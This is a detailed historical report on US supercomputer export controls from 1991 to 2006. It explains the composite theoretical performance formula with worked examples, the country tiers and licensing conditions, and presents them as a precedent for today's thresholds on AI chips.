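# US Export Controls on Supercomputers by Performance Threshold, 1991–2006, as a Precedent for Limits on Computing Power

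## What the United States was controlling, and under what rules

From 1991 to 2006, the United States used a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP) to decide whether a company needed an individual licence to export it. CTP was an estimate of peak speed, calculated from the hardware and measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence if a computer's CTP exceeded the limit for the buyer's country. Officials raised the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers grew faster, and in 2006 they replaced CTP with another measure, adjusted peak performance, under which few ordinary machines reach the limit. US rules on AI chips have used numerical performance limits since 2022, which has renewed interest in the older controls. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, examines them for lessons about restricting computing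 power today.

### Supercomputers around 1990

"Supercomputer" had no fixed technical meaning and referred to whichever machines were fastest at the time. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, adds that manufacturers built few of them and charged tens of millions of dollars for each. The American company Cray Research opened the market in the mid-1970s. Its Cray-1 had a theoretical peak of 160 million floating-point operations per second (160 Mflops). Floating-point operations are the arithmetic on very large and very small numbers that scientific work needs. Japanese firms caught up in the early 1980s, and the two countries had almost no competitors for the rest of the decade.

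The Cray machines got their speed from vector processing. An ordinary scalar processor carries out one operation per instruction, so adding two lists of a thousand numbers takes a thousand add instructions. A vector processor applies a single instruction to the whole list, feeding the pairs of numbers through its circuits in a stream. Simulations of airflow or explosions suit this design well because they repeat the same arithmetic at every point of a grid.

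Early supercomputers were also easy to track because they were large, there were few of them, and they needed prolonged support from the company that sold them (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). A buyer who secretly obtained one would have struggled to hide it or get it serviced.

By 1990, designers could also reach high speeds by putting hundreds of cheap, mass-market microprocessors to work on the same problem, instead of using one exotic processor. Intel's iPSC/860, which went on sale that year, used a commercial Intel chip, standard memory and the disk drives found in most workstations (the powerful desktop computers that engineers used). In *High-Performance Computing* (1994), Goodman, Levin and colleagues, an American and Russian group, examined the machine part by part and found only one piece of hardware that would be hard to get,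 the Intel chips that passed messages between processors. Customers were by then buying about 500,000 workstations a year worldwide. Manufacturers made the leading microprocessors in runs of 100,000 or more, and a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of them.

The same group looked at the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in links for connecting it to others of its kind. Over a million existed. With standard parts and standard software, a user could join several hundred into a system with a theoretical peak of several hundred Mflops, well above the Cray-1. But Intel had put hundreds of man-years into the software that made its parallel machines usable, and the group judged that without it the hardware was "all but useless". A formula that rated hardware could not account for the difference this software made. In 1994 the group thought such sophisticated software was still reasonably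 controllable, but did not expect the chips to be.

### What governments feared

In June 1991, when the United States and Japan agreed on joint rules, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) gave the development of nuclear weapons and missiles as the main concern. President George H. W. Bush added code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare in a message to Congress the next year.

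Weapons laboratories used supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, which let a country learn about a bomb without setting one off. Code-breakers could use them to go through the possible keys to a cipher until they found the right one. Aircraft designers calculated airflow and radar reflections, and for the F-22 fighter they had to use a Cray to optimise both together. Submarine designers modelled quieter hull shapes, while navies searching for submarines needed results from their sensor data within minutes or seconds.

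The belief that designing a nuclear weapon takes enormous computing power "is not and never was true", according to Goodman and colleagues. They noted that the designers of the first bombs had mechanical calculators, and they thought data from real nuclear tests mattered more than fast machines. They still saw a use for the controls against countries that already had weapons and wanted better ones, since simulation could partly replace testing. Their judgements about particular programmes are best read as informed estimates, because they had about three months for the whole study and could interview only a fraction of the military's computer users.

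The way Goodman and colleagues framed the problem has lasted better than the estimates. They required more than military use to justify a control. An important military task had to be impossible or badly degraded without a fast computer, a hostile country had to have the scientists and factories to use the results, and the sellers had to be able to keep the machines away from that country. Goodman and colleagues thought a strong case could be made for all three during the Cold War, but a weaker one by 1995.

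### Licences and the agencies that granted them

Computers are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A weather service and a bomb designer could order the same model. American companies would have lost their civilian customers abroad under an outright ban, so the government relied on export licences instead. To get a licence for a particular sale, the exporter told officials what it wanted to ship, who would receive it and how the buyer planned to use it. Officials could approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

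Conditions on supercomputer exports could be severe. Goodman and colleagues mention round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, software that logged what it was computing, and limits on who could go near it. Refusals appear to have been rarer. The Wisconsin Project reported in *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* that Commerce turned down less than 2 percent of the high-technology applications it received. The Wisconsin Project campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons and was arguing that industry had little to complain about. But companies complained mostly about paperwork, delay and sales they never attempted, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. The burden also did not fall mainly on sales to rivals, since Fitzwater noted that most US supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan.

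The legal basis was the Export Administration Act, which Congress passed in 1969 to succeed a 1949 law and rewrote in 1979. The act gave broad authority, and the Commerce Department filled in the details through the Export Administration Regulations, which contained the MTOPS limits. Congress could not agree on a lasting renewal. According to notes in the official text of the *Export Administration Act of 1979* (2001), the act lapsed in 1994, came back into force in November 2000 and lapsed again in August 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force during the gaps by declaring a national emergency. The rules therefore rested on emergency powers for more than ten of the fifteen years in which the government used CTP.

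Commerce ran the system but shared decisions with three other departments: Defense, which worried about how an adversary's armed forces would use a machine, Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and State, which dealt with the other governments involved. The departments often disagreed. In the 1980s an interagency group under Commerce handled supercomputer sales, and Johnston describes the Defense Department delaying or weakening several attempts to loosen the rules. Congress later wrote the four departments' shared role into law for one class of sales. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, an exporter had to apply for a licence if any of the four secretaries objected.

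### CoCom, Japan and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A licence rule in one country achieves little if buyers can get the same goods from another. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. It grew to seventeen members, including most of NATO and Japan. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, and a member could block another member's sale. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* stresses that CoCom was nonetheless informal. It never had treaty status, because several governments preferred not to advertise that they were discriminating against Soviet trade.

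Accounts differ on how well CoCom's controls worked for computers. Galeev and Sastry list smuggled mainframes and supercomputers, and note that the United States was the only member that controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. Goodman and colleagues know of few cases in which a Cold War adversary secretly obtained and used a Western high-performance machine. The accounts differ largely because they count different machines. Galeev and Sastry's best-known computer case, a 1983 diversion of VAX machines, involved what Goodman and colleagues class as minicomputers, which were far less powerful than a Cray. Adversaries seem to have obtained smaller machines but mostly not large scientific ones.

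CoCom controlled exports only to communist countries, so its lists did not cover a supercomputer sold to a non-communist state with a nuclear programme. Once Japan could also build supercomputers, the United States could no longer control those sales alone. In 1984 the two governments reached a separate understanding to coordinate exports of about ten named models. The 1991 version committed each government to consult the other before any supercomputer went to a country that worried them, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The United States also hoped to bring in European countries whose firms seemed about to enter the market.

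The understanding made American policy depend on Japanese consent, which could slow any loosening or tightening of the controls. When the Clinton administration sought to raise the common limit in 1993, Japan agreed only to a smaller increase. American manufacturers meanwhile complained that Japan enforced the rules loosely.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and its members could not agree on which countries to restrict. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members, including Russia, keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but the arrangement names no target countries and each government makes its own licensing decisions. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a member that refused to license a sensitive item had to tell the others within 60 days, but another member could still sell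 the same item to the same buyer. For computers, the members therefore coordinated mainly through the lists, so American rules were likely to use whatever measure of speed the Wassenaar members adopted.

### From a list of machines to a number

Through the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed a licence. This became unworkable once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for the first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Officials then had to define the line between ordinary computers and supercomputers.

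Under the 1984 understanding, Commerce at first published no rules. It settled definitions and safeguards with the handful of manufacturers, one sale at a time, and added a new machine to the controlled group when its speed passed an unpublished threshold of 100 Mflops. Exporters came to regard the decisions as arbitrary and lobbied for a published definition, partly, Johnston writes, because they hoped to limit the Defense Department's interference with sales of smaller machines. Congress required such a definition in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. That December Commerce proposed 160 Mflops, the rating of the Cray-1, and in January 1990 it followed with three separate limits for different groups of countries.

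Mflops counted only one kind of arithmetic and ignored how many digits each number carried. In June 1990 CoCom adopted CTP, which accounted for other kinds of arithmetic and the number of digits, and could rate small computers as well as large ones. A year later, the United States and Japan used CTP in their revised understanding, which defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS.

A published rating let a company work out a product's status before offering it to anyone. Nobody had to amend a list each time a new model appeared, and two governments starting from the same specifications would reach the same figure. According to Goodman and colleagues, the formula's designers wanted a simple measure that applied to many kinds of hardware and did not depend on the software or the task. Judging how much a machine would help a particular weapons programme would have required facts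 about the buyer's software and skills that no exporter had and few officials could get.

Case-by-case judgement did not disappear. The number settled who had to ask permission, and officials still weighed each application above the line.

By using a single speed threshold, the government assumed that speed was the feature of a computer that mattered most to military work and that one rating could measure it. Goodman and colleagues doubted that one rating could reliably compare even machines with similar scores, since better software could make up a difference of tens of percentage points. A fixed threshold also went out of date. Commerce had promised periodic reviews and then annual ones, but in 1995 the same study found that reviews were rare and generally came after industry had complained enough.

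### The controls in dates

The United States and Japan concluded their revised understanding in June 1991, and Commerce published the CTP formula in February 1992. After one increase in the limit, Commerce's licensing office, the Bureau of Export Administration, issued much looser rules in January 1996. The stated aim was to end controls on computers that were widely available abroad or would be within two years. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies to near-embargoed states.

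Then American machines were found in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute. Congress responded with the 1998 defence act, passed in November 1997, which required exporters to notify Commerce before many sales to third-tier countries. The limits still kept rising, and in January 2002 the Bush administration more than doubled the licence limit for that tier. By then several official and independent reviews had called for abandoning MTOPS. The Wassenaar members replaced it with adjusted peak performance in December 2005, and the United States followed in 2006.

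## How composite theoretical performance was calculated

To rate a computer for export, a company calculated the machine's composite theoretical performance (CTP) from its technical specifications, without having to run a program. The company worked out the peak speed of each arithmetic circuit and reduced the figure for circuits that handled numbers with fewer bits. It then added the fastest circuit's figure to a fraction of the figure for each other circuit. The total was the CTP, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

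CTP replaced an older formula, the processing data rate, which had proved hard to interpret. Lawrence (1989) addressed these difficulties at Commerce's request in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*. Commerce had also considered dropping some of its formulas, and asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, whether officials could instead time real programs, known as benchmarks, on the machines.

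August 1991 is a better starting date than 1990 for the American controls based on CTP. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a manual from Commerce's licensing office, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, dates the formula to 1990 and Commerce's first use of it to evaluate exports to August 1991. The earlier date fits CoCom's adoption of CTP in June 1990, but American officials used the older formula, the processing data rate, for another year. In a newspaper column of May 1991, *If You Like Pointless Exercises*, Gordon Bell still called the processing data rate the current measure and CTP a proposed one. Commerce issued its first manual, *A Practitioner's Guide to Composite Theoretical Performance*, in November 1991. McLoughlin and Fergusson's date of 1992 refers only to Commerce's definition of a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS.

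### What the designers wanted

Both manuals start from the same four requirements. The rating had to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number.

These aims ruled out benchmarks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, better software can double the speed of some applications, so two companies could have reported very different results for the same machine. Officials could check the result of a formula against a data sheet, but to check a benchmark they would have needed the computer and the right software. The drawback was that CTP gave only an upper limit on a machine's performance, and officials could not tell from it how close any program would come to that limit.

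Bell, then chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, thought this was a bad trade-off. He argued that no machine could deliver the speed that CTP implied, because the formula mixed different kinds of operation with "some random constants". An engineer could at least confirm the older rating by experiment. He wanted Commerce to choose one or two established benchmarks to suit the use it was trying to control, such as Linpack, which times the solution of a large set of equations. Bell's company had an interest in the outcome, but he was right that MTOPS was an index rather than a count of anything physical. Its constants were judgements about the relative value of different kinds of operation. His alternative would have made Commerce choose which military uses mattered most, and would have brought back the dependence on software that the designers were trying to avoid.

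### Rating one computing element

A technical note to *Category 4*, the computer chapter of Commerce's list of controlled goods, gives the full method. The calculation starts from the computing element, typically an arithmetic logic unit, the circuit that carries out arithmetic. One chip can contain several computing elements. Exporters left out circuits that only ran disks, screens or network connections.

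For each element, the exporter first found the effective calculating rate, R. This rate depended on t, the time in microseconds that the element took to carry out one operation, so 1/t gave millions of operations per second.

| What the element could do | Effective calculating rate R |
|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | the larger of 1/t(add) and 1/t(multiply) |
| Fixed-point arithmetic | 1/(3 × t(add)), or 1/t(multiply) if it could not add |
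| Both | work out both rates |
| Simple logic only | 1/(3 × t(logic)) |
| Special logic, using none of the listed operations | results per second × word length/64 |

Fixed-point arithmetic is usually arithmetic on whole numbers. Because of the 3 in the formula, a whole-number addition counted a third as much as a floating-point addition that took the same time.

Commerce told exporters to assume best-case performance throughout. Most fast processors are pipelined, meaning that a new operation can start in every clock cycle even though each may take several cycles to finish. The exporter used the rate with the pipeline full. If an element could do several identical operations in one cycle, the exporter divided the cycle time by the number of operations. If it could do an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle, the exporter counted it as two elements. If a manufacturer claimed in a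 manual or brochure that circuits worked simultaneously, the exporter had to treat them that way.

The next step adjusted for word length, the number of bits in the numbers the element handled. Longer words carry more digits. The exporter multiplied the rate by a factor L to get the element's theoretical performance, TP:

TP = R × L, where L = (1/3 + WL/96)

WL is the word length in bits. At 64 bits, the usual length for scientific work, L is 1. At 32 bits it is 2/3, at 16 bits it is 1/2, and at 128 bits it is 5/3. Halving a word length of 64 bits or less therefore reduced an operation's value by no more than a third. The exporter repeated the calculation for every word length the element supported and kept the highest result.

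Bell had complained that fast logical operations on 16-bit data could earn the same rating as 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The formula in *Category 4* allowed this, but a simple logic processor needed six times as many operations, because the formula divided its operation rate by 3 and multiplied it by a word-length factor of 1/2.

### Adding the elements together

If a computer had only one element, its CTP was the TP of that element. Otherwise the exporter ranked the elements from fastest to slowest and combined them:

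CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + ... + Cn × TPn

Each C is a coefficient for how closely the elements were connected. When elements shared memory, every coefficient was 0.75, so the hundredth element counted for three-quarters of its speed, just as the second did. In a real machine, however, processors tend to wait longer for memory as more of them share it.

The designers made an allowance for this problem in small computers. If the ordinary calculation gave no more than 194 MTOPS, and the elements were slow and took turns on a single channel to memory, the exporter could divide the 0.75 coefficient by the number of elements sharing the channel. Eight processors of 20 MTOPS each would score 125 by the ordinary method and about 33 with the allowance. The cut-off was one unit below the 195 MTOPS line for supercomputers, so the allowance never applied to a machine that reached that line by the ordinary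 method.

For elements that did not share memory and instead exchanged data over channels, the coefficients fell as the machine grew:

| Position of the element in the ranking | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × k |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × k |
| above 256 | 0.30 × k |

The factor k was the data rate of the channels connected to the element, divided by 20 megabytes per second, up to a maximum of 1. For elements 2 to 12, exporters ignored k if the element was rated above 50 MTOPS.

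Suppose a machine has 256 elements of 100 MTOPS each and fast channels. The first element counts in full, and the other 255, in three groups, add 23.25, 19.2 and 86.4 times its score. The CTP is therefore 12,985, about half the raw total of 25,600. If each element has only 10 megabytes per second of channel capacity, k is 0.5 and the CTP falls to 6,955. If the 256 elements shared memory, the CTP would be 19,225. Ordinary computers joined by a local network did not count as one machine, however many there were.

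### From clock speed to MTOPS

AMD's Opteron, a widely used server chip, shows how the steps fit together. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, each processor in the 2.6 GHz version runs at 2,600 million cycles per second and can do one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per cycle.

A cycle lasts 1/2,600 of a microsecond, so the rate R for addition is 2,600. The word length is 64 bits, so L is 1 and the TP is 2,600. Multiplication gets the same score. Since the processor can do both at once, the exporter treats it as two elements and discounts one of them:

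2,600 + 0.75 × 2,600 = 4,550 MTOPS

This figure is more than twenty times the 195 MTOPS that defined a supercomputer in 1991, and it counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. A complete rating would be higher, because the exporter also had to include the processor's whole-number circuits and any faster short-word operations.

The manual also describes a server in which four such processors share memory. It has eight elements of 2,600 MTOPS each, and all but one get the discount:

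2,600 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) = 16,250 MTOPS

The coefficients applied to elements, and each processor's rating of 4,550 already included a discount. Starting from one processor's finished rating and discounting the other three would wrongly count that discount twice, giving 4,550 × (1 + 3 × 0.75), or about 14,790.

The same point explains a figure the government used in 2002. When President George W. Bush raised the licence limit for tier 3 countries to 190,000 MTOPS, his administration justified the increase by the expected arrival of servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, such servers "approach" 190,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson put a single Itanium at 6,500 MTOPS.

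Treating each Itanium as a single element gives the server a rating of 6,500 × (1 + 31 × 0.75), or about 157,600 MTOPS, which is 17 percent too low. Applying no discount gives 208,000, which is too high. The real figure had to lie in between because each chip's rating already combined many elements. For example, Intel lists fifteen execution units for the 800 MHz version.

Ratings that Intel published for later Itaniums allow a closer estimate. Divided by clock speed, they come to exactly 30.5 theoretical operations per cycle for the chips with four cores (complete processors on one chip) and 60.5 for those with eight. Every element but the fastest counts at 0.75, so a rating equals three-quarters of the undiscounted total plus a quarter of the fastest element's score. Both figures fit if the elements of each core add up to 10 operations per cycle before discounting, with the fastest contributing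 2:

- four cores: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 2 = 30.5
- eight cores: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 2 = 60.5

One core would then rate 8 theoretical operations per cycle, or 6,400 MTOPS at 800 MHz, close to the 6,500 reported for the first Itanium. A 32-processor server would rate 0.75 × 320 + 0.25 × 2 = 240.5 operations per cycle, or 192,400 MTOPS at 800 MHz. The official figure is within about 1 percent of this, assuming that the first Itanium did about as much per cycle as its successors.

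The calculation also overstates how much faster most programs run on machines with many processors. The 32-processor server scores 30 times as much as one processor, but few programs would run 30 times faster on it, because the processors compete for memory and wait for one another. The discount of a quarter does little to correct this. In a chip with many elements, nearly all of the discount is already included in the rating of the single chip, so adding more chips barely lowers the score per chip. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) gives similar figures for a chip due that autumn: 6,100 MTOPS alone and about 24,000 for a machine with four.

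### What the rating left out

In the same report, GAO listed some of what MTOPS did not measure, including the time a processor needs to fetch data from memory. A processor that can do billions of additions a second does none while it waits for data. GAO also listed the speed of the bus (the set of wires that carries data between the parts of a computer) and how processors are connected to each other.

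GAO's complaint about connections was right in practice, although the formula included k to account for them. But k reached its maximum at 20 megabytes per second. By about 2000, another entry in *Category 4* separately controlled connecting equipment faster than 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than sixty times that speed. The formula therefore gave a link at 20 megabytes per second the same credit as one fast enough to need its own control.

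A chip's MTOPS rating depended as much on the number of operations it performed per cycle as on its clock rate. Another of GAO's criticisms, that MTOPS was heavily, "if not exclusively", dependent on clock rate, therefore went too far. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, ran at 1.13 GHz, less than half the clock rate of the Opteron, but its 64-bit floating-point units would have given it more than three times the rating.

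In December 1997, before GAO's report, officials, industry representatives and academics met under Defense Department sponsorship to decide whether MTOPS was good enough to compare current and future computers. They found that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of 2 relative to the rating, because computer designs had become so varied, and they expected the gap to widen as the technology changed. This mattered for a legal limit, because a machine rated well below it might do more useful work than one rated just above it.

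GAO collected harsher opinions in 2000. Officials from the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and representatives of the computer industry agreed that MTOPS was outdated and no longer valid for deciding which computers needed a licence. The officials' agreement carries more weight because, unlike industry, they had no motive to attack the measure in order to loosen controls. Commerce's technical advisory committee warned that computers with the same performance would receive different treatment. In 2001, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also called for an end to MTOPS.

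McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the measure also had defenders, who valued a common scale that worked for any type of computer, gave companies continuity, and allowed officials to raise the limits as technology advanced. There was no agreed replacement, and the defenders preferred an imperfect number to none. In its 2002 reply to GAO, Commerce said it would need a change in the law to replace or abolish MTOPS.

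Even a better formula would have had limits. Goodman and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that some military systems, such as those for command and control, depended mainly on communication between computers, which a rating of processing power could not capture. A later study for the Defense and Commerce departments, which GAO cites, treated MTOPS as only a rough guide to what a task needed. If a problem had run on a machine with a given rating, a machine with a higher rating might still be unable to solve it, and one with a lower rating might be able to.

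### Why ordinary machines came out too high

The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless judged in 2006 that CTP had worked effectively for more than a decade. It credited the designers with anticipating that processors would become much faster and more complicated. Clock speeds rose nearly a hundredfold, and the number of circuits on a chip rose at least a thousandfold. Processors that had once taken up several chips came to fit on one, and later a single chip could hold several processors. The formula still worked because it rated computing elements regardless of how they were distributed across chips.

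That verdict is generous, given what Commerce's own officials had told GAO six years earlier. CTP lasted in the sense that exporters could still calculate it for almost any new machine. But the bureau and the critics agreed that it ranked machines poorly, because it scored computers built from mass-market processors far too high compared with vector supercomputers.

Multimedia instructions were one reason CTP overstated the scientific capability of ordinary processors. In the 1990s, chip makers began adding circuits for sound and video, which need many small calculations on short numbers. Such a circuit might do either one 64-bit addition or two 32-bit additions in a cycle. Doing two 32-bit additions doubles R but reduces L only to 2/3, so the rating rises by a third, even though the chip is no better at 64-bit scientific work. Exporters had to use whichever word length scored highest. In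 the rule that abolished CTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) estimated that short-word operations overstated the scientific capability of these chips by as much as a factor of two.

The other cause was the gap between peak and delivered speed. Vector processors usually come much closer to their peak on scientific problems than ordinary processors do, and CTP measured only the peak. On 64-bit floating-point arithmetic alone, one Cray X1E processor rates 15,820 MTOPS, about 3.5 times the Opteron's 4,550. The weights Commerce adopted in 2006 counted 90 percent of peak for vector processors and 30 percent for others. By those weights, the Cray processor equals about ten Opterons. The weights are rough averages, and Commerce noted that efficiency varied widely between systems. Even so, under a formula that rated the Cray at 3.5 Opterons, a group of cheap processors would need a licence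 well before it could match the Cray's delivered speed.

This mattered little when the fastest computers were mostly vector machines and a high peak usually meant a powerful scientific computer. As manufacturers turned to large numbers of ordinary processors, a high CTP became easy to reach with parts anyone could buy, and so became a weaker sign that a machine was unusual.

By the end, CTP was also no longer easy to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a chip's design to work out which elements could run at the same time, and experts could disagree on the answer. The Cray X1E's processor, for example, has eight vector pipelines, each of which does an addition and a multiplication in every cycle. If the exporter treats the eight additions as one element working eight times as fast, and the eight multiplications as another, the rating is 15,820 MTOPS. If the exporter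 counts sixteen separate elements, the rating is about 13,840 MTOPS, because the discount applies to fifteen elements instead of one.

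## Country tiers, end users and licences

Under the rules of January 1996, whether a computer needed an export licence depended on its destination as well as its MTOPS rating. A company could send an 8,000 MTOPS computer to Seoul without a licence but not to Beijing. For a slower machine bound for Beijing, the need for a licence could also depend on who would use it. No single speed defined a controlled computer any longer, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) removed the word "supercomputer" from the rules.

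### The four tiers

Officials placed every country in one of four computer tiers. Any computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS or less could normally go to the first three tiers without a licence. Above that level the tiers differed:

| Tier | Example countries | Licence limit, January 1996 | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia, Mexico | none | not needed |
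| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Poland, Brazil, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS | generally approve |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes | generally approve for civilian buyers, case by case for the others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria, near-total embargo on the rest | generally deny |

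The administration told GAO that it had assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: weapons programmes and other security concerns, membership of non-proliferation and export control agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls, its relations with the United States, any UN sanctions, and its licensing history. Relations with the United States were only one of the six, which helps to explain why Israel shared a tier with Russia and China.

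Hong Kong stayed in tier 2 after it returned to Chinese rule in 1997, while China was in tier 3. An exporter could therefore ship a 9,000 MTOPS machine to Hong Kong without a licence, though sending it on to the mainland required American permission. GAO considered this a potential risk if Hong Kong's control over its own exports weakened.

Resale from friendly countries posed the same difficulty. Foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American resale rules on machines that had left the United States without a licence. GAO could not establish whether any computers had left tier 1 this way. The tier structure did not change until the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged tier 2 into tier 1.

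### Two limits for tier 3

In tier 3, the administration wanted to concentrate on military buyers and weapons programmes while making civilian sales easier, so it set two limits. Computers rated below 2,000 MTOPS mostly needed no licence, and those above 7,000 mostly needed one, whoever the buyer was. Between the two limits, an exporter needed a licence to sell to an air force but not to a bank.

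Under this system, exporters had to make the first decision about what kind of buyer they were dealing with, and they applied for a licence only if they concluded that they needed one. Before 1996, officials with access to intelligence reports had reviewed most such sales. After the change, a company's sales office had to find out whether a customer did military work or designed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and the company faced civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

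Commerce published a list of warning signs and urged companies to ask when in doubt, but some officials and industry representatives told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, particularly China. Sometimes only the US government had that information. The restriction on military sales applied to *known* military users, so a company that learned little about its customer had less reason to stop the sale.

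When GAO asked the officials responsible why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, they could neither give the reasoning nor produce documents showing it. Goodman and colleagues, whose study the officials had relied on for the other limits, had concluded that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control.

The new rules removed most of the licensing work. Commerce received 459 applications for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 125 in fiscal year 1997. Approvals fell from 395 to 42, and refusals rose from one to six. Exporters withdrew the rest. GAO cautioned that the change in rules might not account for the whole decline, but almost 96 percent of the high-performance computers exported over about two years were shipped without an individual licence.

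### A server for a Chinese university

Suppose a Chinese university orders a server with four Intel Pentium III Xeon processors running at 550 MHz, a mid-range machine of 1999. The American seller starts by rating it. In a 1999 report, GAO gave the manufacturer's estimate as 4,584 MTOPS. The formula gives the same figure, allowing for rounding, if each chip has two computing elements, an adder and a multiplier, and each completes two 32-bit operations per cycle. An element then scores 550 × 2 × 2/3, or about 733 MTOPS. The server has eight of them sharing memory:

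733.3 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) = 4,583 MTOPS

The exporter classifies its own product, and no official checks this number before the sale. The exporter must be able to defend the result if the government asks.

The seller next looks up China, finds it in tier 3, and compares the rating with both limits. The same processor could lead to any of three outcomes under the 1996 rules, depending on how many the university ordered:

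| Processors | Rating in MTOPS | University with civilian uses only | Military user or weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,283 | no licence | no licence for ordinary military use |
| 2 | 2,383 | no licence | licence |
| 4 | 4,584 | no licence | licence |
| 8 | 8,983 | licence | licence |

Whether the four-processor server needs a licence depends on what the seller knows about the university. Its physics department might only teach undergraduates, or it might also hold contracts from the Chinese armed forces. If the seller knows that the machine will do military work, it must apply for a licence. If its enquiries turn up only teaching and civilian research, it can use License Exception CTP, a standing permission that requires no application. The Bureau of Export Administration created this permission in January 1996 as General License G-CTP and was using the new name by December.

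Under the exception, the university still could not pass the server to a military user or send it abroad without American permission. It also had to keep nationals of the seven tier 4 countries from using the machine, in person or over a network, which meant checking foreign students' passports before giving them accounts.

From February 1998, the seller also had to notify Commerce and wait ten days, and it needed a licence if any reviewing agency objected. Even if none objected, the rule published in the Federal Register (1998) kept the seller responsible for anything it knew about a forbidden use.

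Finally, the seller had to record the date of shipment, the names and addresses of the end user and every intermediary, the rating, the number of machines, their value and their intended use. Exporters also reported these sales to Commerce. GAO found that one company sold through several resellers but reported only one, and that another gave "resale" as the end use of several computers, so the government could not tell from these reports who had ended up with the machines.

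### Adding to a computer already installed

A buyer could have avoided the limits by ordering a small server and then more processors to enlarge it. The 1996 rules therefore barred exporters from using the licence exception for parts they knew would raise a computer's performance above the limit. When a licence application included additions to an existing system, officials rated the enlarged system.

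*General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, issued by the renamed Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the example of a customer that owns a 69,000 MTOPS system and wants to add 140,000 MTOPS. The exporter must put the combined 209,000 MTOPS on the application, even though neither part would have needed a licence by itself under the tier 3 limit of 190,000 MTOPS at the time.

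An upgraded machine's rating could be lower than the sum of its parts' ratings. If the Chinese university bought four more processors for its four-processor server, adding the two ratings would give about 9,170 MTOPS, but the CTP formula gives 8,983 because it counts only one computing element in the enlarged machine in full. Both figures are above 7,000, so the seller would need a licence for the upgrade, though not for the same parts sold as a separate server.

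The rule depended on the seller knowing what the customer already owned. In 1998, GAO noted that some computers allowed users to add processors without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. No agency could show GAO a case in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine this way, though a hidden upgrade would be hard to find. Some products were harder to upgrade. Three large makers of eight-processor Pentium servers told GAO in 1999 that customers had to come back to them for modifications before a new processor would work.

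### What a licence could require

If the university ordered the eight-processor server, the seller had to apply for a licence. Once the other departments had reviewed the application, the Commerce Department could ask for a security safeguard plan, in which the buyer promised to protect the computer and use it only for approved work. The 1996 rules listed 36 conditions that officials could choose from. They ranged from promises about where the computer would stay and what it would do to requirements that would have forced a computing centre to reorganise.

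Under the strictest conditions, the exporter's staff would do all the maintenance, keep spare parts locked away, and have sole access to the operating system's source code. Users could write and test programs freely, but before running one at full scale they would need security staff and the exporter's representatives to certify that it matched the approved purpose. No one could connect the machine to an outside network without the bureau's permission. An independent consultant would audit it every quarter at the buyer's expense.

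Universities posed a particular problem because many departments could use one computer. One licence condition required a university to set up a group of experts from each department authorised to use the machine. The group would review every request for computer time and report each month on runs that exceeded their agreed size. Banks, insurers and airline reservation systems usually got lighter conditions because their computers did a narrow range of commercial work.

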